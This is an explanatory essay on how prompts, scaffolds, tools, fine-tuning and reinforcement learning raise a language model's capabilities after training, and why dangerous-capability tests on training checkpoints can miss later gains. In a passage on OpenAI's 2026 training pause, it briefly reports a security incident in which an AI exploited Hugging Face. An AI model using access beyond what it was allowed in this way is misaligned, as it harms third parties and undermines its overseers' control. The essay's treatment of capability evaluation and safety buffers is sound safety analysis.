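# How much AI capability is unlocked after training, and what that means for warnings from inside training runs

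## What can be measured during a training run, and what can change afterwards?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code and can operate other programs. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. Developers test the unfinished model, mostly to see whether training is going well, but also to look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A developer that finds such an ability early can stop before the model reaches anyone else.

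A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Developers keep training the model after the test, and they and their users then find better ways to use it, such as giving it clearer instructions, a web browser or more time to work. Any of these changes can let the model succeed at a task it failed before. How useful the early tests are therefore depends on how large the later gains are and whether anyone can predict them.

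### How developers make a model

Most leading companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data, the saved intermediate versions and how many days each stage took.

Work on the larger Olmo model, which has 32 billion weights, began with pretraining. In this stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The team used about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, which took roughly 44 days. Two short stages followed, each using 100 billion tokens. The first strengthened mathematics, programming and question answering, and the second prepared the model for long documents. The result was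 a base model, which continues text but has had little training in following instructions. The line between a base model and its later versions is not sharp, because the team included some instructions and worked reasoning in the first short stage to prepare the model for later training.

Post-training took about nine days. The team fine-tuned the model on example answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Commercial developers do much the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its models learn through RL to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Post-training can have a large effect. On MATH, a set of competition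 problems, the Olmo base model scored 43.8% and the finished reasoning model scored 96.2%, although the comparison is rough because the scores come from different test suites.

The finished model is the set of weights that the developer releases or uses internally. On its own, it only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, built scaffolds that let a model repeatedly choose between taking an action, such as running a command, and reasoning further. Results also depend on inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. This rises when the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a curve of performance against reasoning effort instead of a single score.

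Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call all such techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five types: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among many candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compare the techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. They found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which makes it affordable for many people who could never pay to train a leading model. That figure predates long RL runs. After releasing Olmo 3, the Olmo team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors, using about 12% as much processor time as the main pretraining run.

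### What developers measure on a checkpoint

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint or, in Anthropic's term, a snapshot. The developer can run and test this copy like any other model.

The easiest signal to measure is the loss, which is roughly the model's error rate at the task it is training on. Loss tends to fall smoothly during training, but it is a poor guide to any particular skill. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that overall performance has improved steadily with more compute and data while specific abilities have sometimes jumped, though researchers dispute how real the jumps are. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes the same pattern within a single run, where the loss falls smoothly but the ability appears abruptly. The study looked for earlier signs inside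 the model and tested a forecasting rule, fixed in advance, on ten new runs of a configuration it had not used before. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten, and the rule gave no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the ability could never appear.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, but early in training they can be useless. A weak model may do no better than chance on mathematics or multiple-choice questions, and its score then stays flat while it is in fact improving. The Olmo team's remedy was to measure how probable the model makes the correct written answer:

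bits per byte = −log₂ p(correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

This number can fall well before the model gets any question right. It can be used only when someone has already written down a correct answer, so it is a poor fit for a task such as breaking into a network.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines dangerous-capability tests as tests of whether a system is approaching or has passed a level of ability that enables severe harm. Some are question sets. In others, the model attempts a real task with a scaffold, or experts try to plan an attack with the model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on one set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on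 the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it.

Testing a later checkpoint can reveal less about a model's capabilities than testing an earlier one, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and a refusal looks like a failure. For this reason, Anthropic ran much of its biological testing on an earlier snapshot without the safeguards.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers study weaker models before a large training run, test for extreme risks at regular intervals during it, and pause if the results are worrying enough. The developer could then find out why a dangerous ability appeared, change the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Pausing is relatively easy at that stage because no customer depends on the model and no outsider has a copy, unless someone has stolen one. Early warning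 matters even more to people who believe that humanity must succeed on its first attempt with a dangerously capable system. Regulators have adopted part of the idea. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice asks for lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release.

### Why a clean result may not settle the matter

The argument against relying on these tests is short.

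1. A test on a checkpoint measures what the checkpoint does under the elicitation of that day, meaning the effort that the testers put into getting its best performance with the prompts, tools, scaffold and inference compute they had.
2. Later work, on the weights or on the program around them, can raise that performance by a large and poorly known amount.
3. Therefore a clean result does not show that the system eventually built from the checkpoint is safe.

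Let *m* be the measured level of ability, *D* the level at which it becomes dangerous, and *g* the later gain. A clean test result shows that *m* < *D*, but safety requires *m* + *g* < *D*, and the test gives no upper limit on *g*.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since testers can only use methods that exist. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits it to preparing the tested model with the tools and scaffolding of "the current ecosystem" in mind. That standard is sensible, but it leaves out tools and scaffolding developed later. The developer also promises to account for AI that speeds up AI research, in an attempt to allow for some of the later improvement.

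The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is an empirical claim. That premise has at least one clear precedent. Shevlane and colleagues recount that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance without any retraining. But *g* may differ between models and tasks. If developers could show that it stays below some limit, they could act at a correspondingly lower test score, and a clean result would be informative again. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a margin, called a safety buffer. The argument is strongest where nobody can say how large the buffer should be.

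A clean result does not prove that a model is safe, but that does not make danger likely. If a checkpoint does the dangerous task with a crude scaffold and a day's effort, better elicitation will not overturn that finding. Checkpoint tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at ruling one out.

### Three gaps after the test

"After training" can refer to several different periods, and the argument has a different force in each.

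The *post-training gap* runs from a pretraining checkpoint to the end of the developer's own post-training. Post-training changes the weights a great deal, and developers keep improving their methods. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that a second version of the open model OLMoE Instruct raised its average test score from 35 to 48 while most of the pretraining stayed the same, so a test on the pretrained weights could not have distinguished the two versions.

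The *pre-release gap* runs from the tests on the finished model to its release. The weights are now fixed, or nearly so, but engineers may still improve the scaffold or allow more inference compute. The company may also be using the model internally. OpenAI ran alignment tests on Astra and restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. A dangerous ability can therefore matter before release, so a developer that counts only the days until public release will overestimate its time to respond.

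The *post-release gap* runs from a model's release to whatever anyone later builds on it, so it has no fixed end. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 it added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI built these agents itself and could repeat its tests. A customer who writes a better scaffold has no duty to repeat them, and neither does a thief with a copy of the weights. When the weights are public, as with Olmo, outsiders can also resume training, so even a large change to the model may happen without the original developer seeing it.

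ARC Evals used 195 moderately easy tasks to measure how much agents built on GPT-4 gained from post-training and from better scaffolding. With a basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. Adding better tools, a revised prompt and a second model to choose among possible actions raised the success rate to 38%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came between the base model and the June release, though the testers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably made it look weaker than it was. They also could not retrain GPT-4 freely, so a determined outsider with the weights might have gained more than the eight points that scaffolding added.

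### RL has checkpoints too

Much of the post-training gap consists of further training runs. During RL, the developer again changes the weights step by step and can save checkpoints and test them for dangerous abilities. Tests on the pretrained model miss an ability that first appears in RL, but tests during the RL run can detect it. Only the gains in the pre-release and post-release gaps can't be measured during any training run.

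A developer can act on this, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that tests on the unreleased Astra could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety policy, and that OpenAI was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

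The checkpoint test was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave for the slowdown. The other was a security incident in which its AI had exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident also bears on how much safety a warning during RL can provide. OpenAI counted frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can combine a very capable model with tools and network access. A model only predicts text during pretraining, but it may already be taking actions during RL, so it could use a dangerous ability in the same run that reveals it.

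Tests during RL still depend on the elicitation methods available at the time, and a better scaffold can appear a month after the last checkpoint. But which tests could have caught a gain depends on the stage at which it arose. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that developers increasingly get their improvements from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. To that extent, tests on pretraining checkpoints are becoming less useful as warnings, and tests during RL more useful.

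## How can a model do more after training, and is the added ability new?

Some techniques that improve a model after training change its weights, and others do not. If a technique only brings out an ability the model already has, testers have some chance of finding that ability in an earlier checkpoint, but no test on that checkpoint can show an ability that later training creates.

### Techniques that leave the weights alone

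A language model uses all the preceding text to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A prompt changes that text and so changes the probabilities, but only for that conversation. Worked examples, which are solved problems placed before the new one, set a pattern of format and method for the model to continue.

Forcing a model to start its answer with a particular word can raise its accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The base model got 10.0% of its answers right. A version trained with RL got 19.3% right and consistently opened with "Alright". When the team made the base model begin with that word and generate the rest itself, it got 13.2% right, which is about a third of the RL gain. Other imitations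 of the RL version lowered accuracy. The RL version often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does only a limited amount of computation per token. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation in total and keeps each result in the text for later steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, recounts earlier experiments in which models could recall facts but struggled to compare or classify them without first writing the facts down. Changing the token limit alone can also change a result. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, selected problems on which RL-trained models outperformed their starting models within 4,000 tokens, 68% to 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

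To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffold detects the request, runs the calculator, search engine or program, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model no longer has to do long multiplication token by token or recall an obscure fact. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that tools can even supply information the model does not contain.

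A scaffold can also give the model a kind of memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold saves the model's notes to a file and feeds them back when needed. The scaffold can also split a long task into parts, test each part and, when a test fails, show the model the error and have it try again. This can help the model complete long tasks much more reliably, even if it is no better at any single step.

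Finally, a model picks each token partly by chance, so repeated attempts at the same problem usually differ. Software can choose among them by taking the most common answer (majority voting), having a second model rate them, or running an objective test, such as checking whether a program passes its test cases.

### How small improvements add up

Small gains in reliability matter most in long tasks. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that all of them must succeed, and that the model gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of how the others went. Then:

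P(whole task succeeds) = *p*ⁿ

A model that is 90% reliable on each step completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.90²⁰). Raising its reliability to 98% per step increases that to about 67% (0.98²⁰). A test of single steps would show a gain of eight points, while success on the whole task rises more than fivefold.

Retries have a similar effect. Suppose the scaffold detects every failed step and retries it once. A step with 90% reliability then fails only 1% of the time, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. If the scaffold detects only half of the failures, the task succeeds 32% of the time. Much of a scaffold's value therefore depends on how well it detects errors.

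These calculations assume that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard, but real tasks often break both assumptions. If a model finds nineteen steps trivial and cannot do the twentieth, its average reliability is 95% and the formula predicts 36% success, but the true rate is zero. When errors occur together, the formula underestimates success. A model that misreads the task in one run out of ten, and otherwise makes no mistakes, also has 90% reliability per step, yet it completes 90% of its runs. Retries would help this model little if it kept misreading the task in the same way.

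For repeated attempts at a whole task, the sum is:

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model solves a task once in 50 tries on average (*p* = 0.02), it has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. A tester who stopped after 16 tries would have a 72% chance of seeing no success.

This calculation assumes independent tries, the same chance of success on each try, and a checker that always recognises a right answer. It overestimates the success rate when *p* is an average over problems of differing difficulty. In a larger run by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the base model solved 10.3% of the AIME problems per try. If every problem had that chance, 16 tries would solve 82% of them. The model actually solved 31%, because some problems were far harder than average and extra tries on those added little.

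Without a perfect checker, the benefit is smaller. In the same team's main run, at least one of 16 answers was right for 30% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 17%. A flawed checker can also limit accuracy, however many attempts the model makes. If a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then on the task that the model solves once in 50 tries, 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones pass out of 1,000 attempts, so an accepted answer is right only 29% of the time. Good checkers exist for many computer programs and for formal proofs, but many other tasks have none. Failed attempts may also have consequences, such as alerting the owner of a network.

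Researchers call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right pass@k. Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they usually make a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains no correct one. With 2 correct attempts among 100, pass@10 is 19%. Because pass@k assumes a perfect checker, it measures what a model can reach rather than what a user would normally get.

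### Techniques that change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make example answers, called demonstrations, more probable. What the model can learn depends on where the demonstrations come from. If they are the model's own best answers, fine-tuning makes rare successes common. If they come from experts or a stronger model, they may contain methods that the model being trained would never have found. Researchers call training on a stronger model's answers distillation.

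RL needs no demonstrations, only a grader. In GRPO, a widely used version, each attempt earns a reward *r*, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm compares it with a group of attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of standard RL, because the model can't learn from the problems that most need new reasoning.

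RL therefore has to begin with things that the model sometimes does already. Researchers disagree about how far beyond them it can go.

### Evidence that RL mostly reveals existing ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better on single attempts, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

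In one experiment, the team used RL to train a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 RL steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
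| After 300 RL steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 RL steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, accuracy on a single attempt more than doubled in the first 150 steps and rose little after that. Meanwhile, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts slowly fell.

The two kinds of model also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to answers written by the RL version, but checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on the answers of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

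*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. On problems the base model solves only occasionally, RL can commit the model to one approach and remove rare approaches that worked. A tester who looked only at the finished model might then miss something the base model could do.

Yang looked more closely at single attempts, comparing 20 released RL models with their starting models. Yang divided each change in score into finishing before the tokens run out, reliability (being right more often once finished), and "reach". Reach covers problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases. Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change attributed to finishing and reliability. Where the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most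 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Some apparent cases of reach turned out to be chance. Yang followed up 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and only five held up. In one batch of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Yang's starting models had already learned to reason at length, largely through distillation, so the results show what a late stage of post-training added, not everything that post-training adds to a base model.

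RL may also change only a small part of what a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had their base model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Substituting about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the RL gain. Each substitution affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, so a few could change a whole solution.

Those few words were hard to find without the RL model. Power sampling, which favours sequences that are already likely under the base model, brought no consistent gain on AIME, and rules for inserting particular words mostly made results worse. Changing a few tokens can therefore make a base model's answer much better, but a tester may have no practical way of knowing which tokens to change.

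A related argument in Interconnects is that a few thousand RL problems can raise a model's mathematics score above what millions of supervised examples achieved, which is easier to explain if the model had learned the necessary skills in pretraining. According to the article, post-training can also teach new skills, but it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new because nobody can check all the pretraining data.

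### Evidence that RL can create ability

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and such lucky answers add up over hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On this measure, an RL-trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

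This objection is reasonable for mathematics, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where guesswork rarely gets a program through all its tests. They also read solutions by hand and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25 of the hardest problems it answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

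Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether the RL-trained model would eventually overtake the base model with more RL. The ProRL project trained for longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that prolonged RL let their model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

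Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found much less of this. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps was only weakly related to reach. Yang's result depends on not counting a problem as unsolved if the starting model ran out of tokens on any attempt. If every problem the starting model never got right counted as unsolved, ProRL v2 would have a reach of 6.7 points. Longer RL may therefore have added something, but this evidence does not show a large expansion.

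Better evidence requires knowing exactly what a model saw in pretraining. To know this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained very small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial word problems. They set the difficulty of each problem by the number of arithmetic operations it needed. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

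Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, RL improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, did raise pass@128. It rose both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gains were about 42%. RL worked much less well when the training problems were too far beyond what the model could do.

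The gain on the longest problems is the clearest case here of RL creating an ability. Testing the base model with 128 attempts would have shown almost no success on them, but training on somewhat easier problems later enabled the model to solve some of them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that developers could repeat the process, training on problems that were once too hard as the model improves. Curriculum RL uses the same idea.

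A further experiment tested the same kind of arithmetic in a different setting, for example with teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When examples from the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RL did not transfer the skill. When simple two-operation examples from that setting made up 1%, RL extended the skill even to problems with 20 operations. Mid-training, a stage of text prediction on narrower data much like Olmo's two short stages, also helped. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

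This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Pretraining data already covers standard mathematics and programming well, so RL has little to add except reliability. It may add more on unfamiliar tasks that build on familiar parts. The exact thresholds come from tiny models and artificial problems, and they probably do not carry over to large models. None of these experiments covers the longest RL runs at leading companies, where models may use tools for hours. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could let RL give a model abilities its base model lacks.

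### Where the line falls

Whether the base model could ever produce a solution is a useless test of whether an ability is new. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every sequence of tokens, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any solution by accident, and almost no ability would count as new.

Li and Liu propose a more practical distinction. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours that it can produce within realistic limits on sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes a behaviour in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds a behaviour to the set.

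Their mathematics shows how elicitation can look like creation. RL often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best possible result under that penalty is:

*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *q* is its probability after training, *R* is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a right answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than a common wrong one and earns one more point of reward. If β is 0.2, training multiplies the right answer's odds relative to the wrong one by e⁵ ≈ 148, so it is still less likely. If β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and it becomes about 22 times more likely than the wrong one. The benchmark score would jump, even though training had only made the model give more often an answer it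 could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, however large its reward.

Long tasks can be different because success may depend on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so complete solutions almost never appear in ordinary sampling. A search program can save promising partial solutions, a grader can reward progress before the final answer, and tools can provide missing information. Li and Liu argue that RL creates abilities mainly when developers combine it with methods like these. They also argue that supervised fine-tuning is more than imitation, because its demonstrations may come from such a search or from a stronger model.

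This definition is useful, but Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, which changes with the budget. A large company may be able to find an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts, while a tester with one afternoon cannot. The same RL run would then count as revealing an existing ability for the company but creating a new one for the tester.

### Skills that may be expensive to add later

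If post-training needs something to build on, a gap left by pretraining may be hard to fill. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens and tested them before any post-training. One test gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would score 33%, and almost every model came close to that. The 8-billion-weight models with the standard Transformer design did best, at about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

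Allen-Zhu argues from earlier controlled experiments that such skills are hard to add after pretraining. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning methods that use little compute and make only small changes to the weights failed to teach it. Fine-tuning all the weights worked only if it went on for about as long as pretraining. The 64 larger models had no post-training, so their results show a gap after pretraining but not how much training it would take to close it.

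New facts can be difficult to add as well. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang (2026) writes that models use data very inefficiently when they learn from small, specialised collections of text after pretraining. To address this, Yang develops a method that expands a small collection into a large and varied set of synthetic texts. Such methods could make knowledge easier to add, so today's limits on what outsiders can add may not last.

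### What a tester could find at a checkpoint

If post-training mostly reveals ability the model already has, a tester with the checkpoint could in principle find that ability before post-training. The direct method is to make many attempts, but the number needed grows as success becomes rarer. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at that confidence would take about 30,000 attempts and a checker that recognises success. A short round of fine-tuning or RL on a copy of the checkpoint may take less compute, because it can make rare successes frequent.

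If post-training creates the ability, the tester can't find it at the checkpoint with any of these methods, unless the trial training is enough to create it. In the experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, a tester could have seen that the base model handled 10 operations and occasionally 14. That might have supported a forecast that it would later manage 20, but the tester could not have seen it do so.

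Long RL and mid-training produce their own checkpoints, where the developer may still notice a new ability. If Allen-Zhu is right about the cost, many outsiders would be unable to add a missing skill to a released model, though a well-funded group with the weights might. Tools are harder to guard against, because a new database or specialised program can supply the missing part of a task as soon as someone connects it to the model, with no training run in which the developer could have tested for the result.

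## How large are the gains when the underlying model is held fixed?

Researchers usually report the effect of a prompt, tool or scaffold in benchmark points. These gains are hard to compare across benchmarks, because ten more points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller achievement than ten more on a test of general knowledge. Gains also depend on the starting setup, so a technique that greatly improves a bare model may add nothing to one that already has good tools.

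### A common unit

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to put such improvements on one scale. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then applies an enhancement that raises its score. Let *C*′ be the compute it would take to train a model of the same family that reaches the higher score without the enhancement. Then:

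CEG = *C*′ ÷ *C*

A CEG of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance on this test as much as training with five times the compute would have. The definition assumes the extra compute goes into ordinary pretraining, not into training aimed at the test.

The team used published results rather than running its own experiments. It looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. One was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG was more than 20. This method gives only a lower limit, because Toolformer might also have beaten an even larger model.

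Where no such pair existed, the team sometimes estimated the CEG from the slope of the scores. In one case, a better way of training a verifier (a model that rates candidate answers) raised a mathematics score by 8 points. In the same experiments, about 200 times as much pretraining compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then:

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

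The table shows some of the results. One-time compute is the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. Running compute is a multiple of the model's normal inference compute.

| Technique | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5–50× |
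| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10× |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80× |
| Verifier that chooses among 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on explanations from a larger model | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1× |
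| InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures together give a fair idea of the typical benefit.

A CEG doesn't include the running cost, which can be high. A company with millions of customers may not be able to afford to run a model 200 times for each answer, but someone who needs only one working answer can. The high running costs in the table are therefore not much of a barrier to getting a model to do something once.

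### Why the figures cannot be multiplied

For several reasons, the combined gain from tools, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier can't be estimated by multiplying their individual figures (20 × 9 × 26, or about 4,700 times the training compute).

Most enhancements help only with certain tasks. Toolformer could call a translation system, but it did not get significantly better at translation. InstructGPT's very high figure is based on how often human judges preferred its answers, which is what its developers had trained it to improve. Extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, so an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 20 on one test does not make a model as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

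The estimated gain from one technique can vary widely between tasks, even within one family of models. Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific text, improved further with majority voting. This raised the estimated CEG from 5 to 6 on school mathematics and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on the harder MATH problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line assumption fails here, so they report a lower limit of 2,000 in their main results instead.

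A high CEG can also mean that pretraining is a poor way to raise a particular score. In the verifier example, if 200 times the compute had added only 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have had a CEG of 200^(8/10) ≈ 69, even though the verifier was no better.

Two enhancements may also correct the same mistakes. When the developers of AlphaCode, an early programming model, added six techniques one after another, its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the steps slightly lowered it. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in scaffold components. It started with a minimal scaffold and measured how well Qwen3.7-Max could write whole programs from scratch. Adding file-handling tools raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding specialised helper agents raised it by 5.9. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered it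 by 4.9. With every component in place, the score rose by 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two largest individual gains.

The gains also depend on the size of the model. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains than in the original results when they tested it on newer models. A figure from 2022 may therefore be too high or too low for a current model. In a follow-up for SaferAI, a group that works on risk assessment, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast enhancements improve over time. They concluded that there was not enough data and that researchers needed to run experiments on how enhancements combine.

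The 2023 survey shows that cheap work on a finished model can improve performance on a particular task as much as a much larger training run would, but it does not give a single number that a developer could use as a safety buffer for every task.

### From base model to agent: the GPT-4 experiment

The survey compared results from teams that used different tests and starting points. ARC Evals (now METR) avoided this problem by giving successive versions of GPT-4 the same 195 tasks. The success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 30% after OpenAI's post-training, then to 38% with the testers' best scaffold.

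The tasks came in 12 families, including repairing faulty servers, building small web services, solving programming puzzles and estimating unknown quantities. Questions and reasoning puzzles made up 61% of the weight, and cybersecurity only 2%. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task. Success had levelled off by that point, so more tokens in the same scaffold would probably have made little difference.

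The testers put a lot of effort into the scaffold. They switched to the message format that OpenAI had trained the model to use, then added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. Each success rate had a margin of error of about six points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points. The result therefore suggests that the gain was modest, but not that it was zero.

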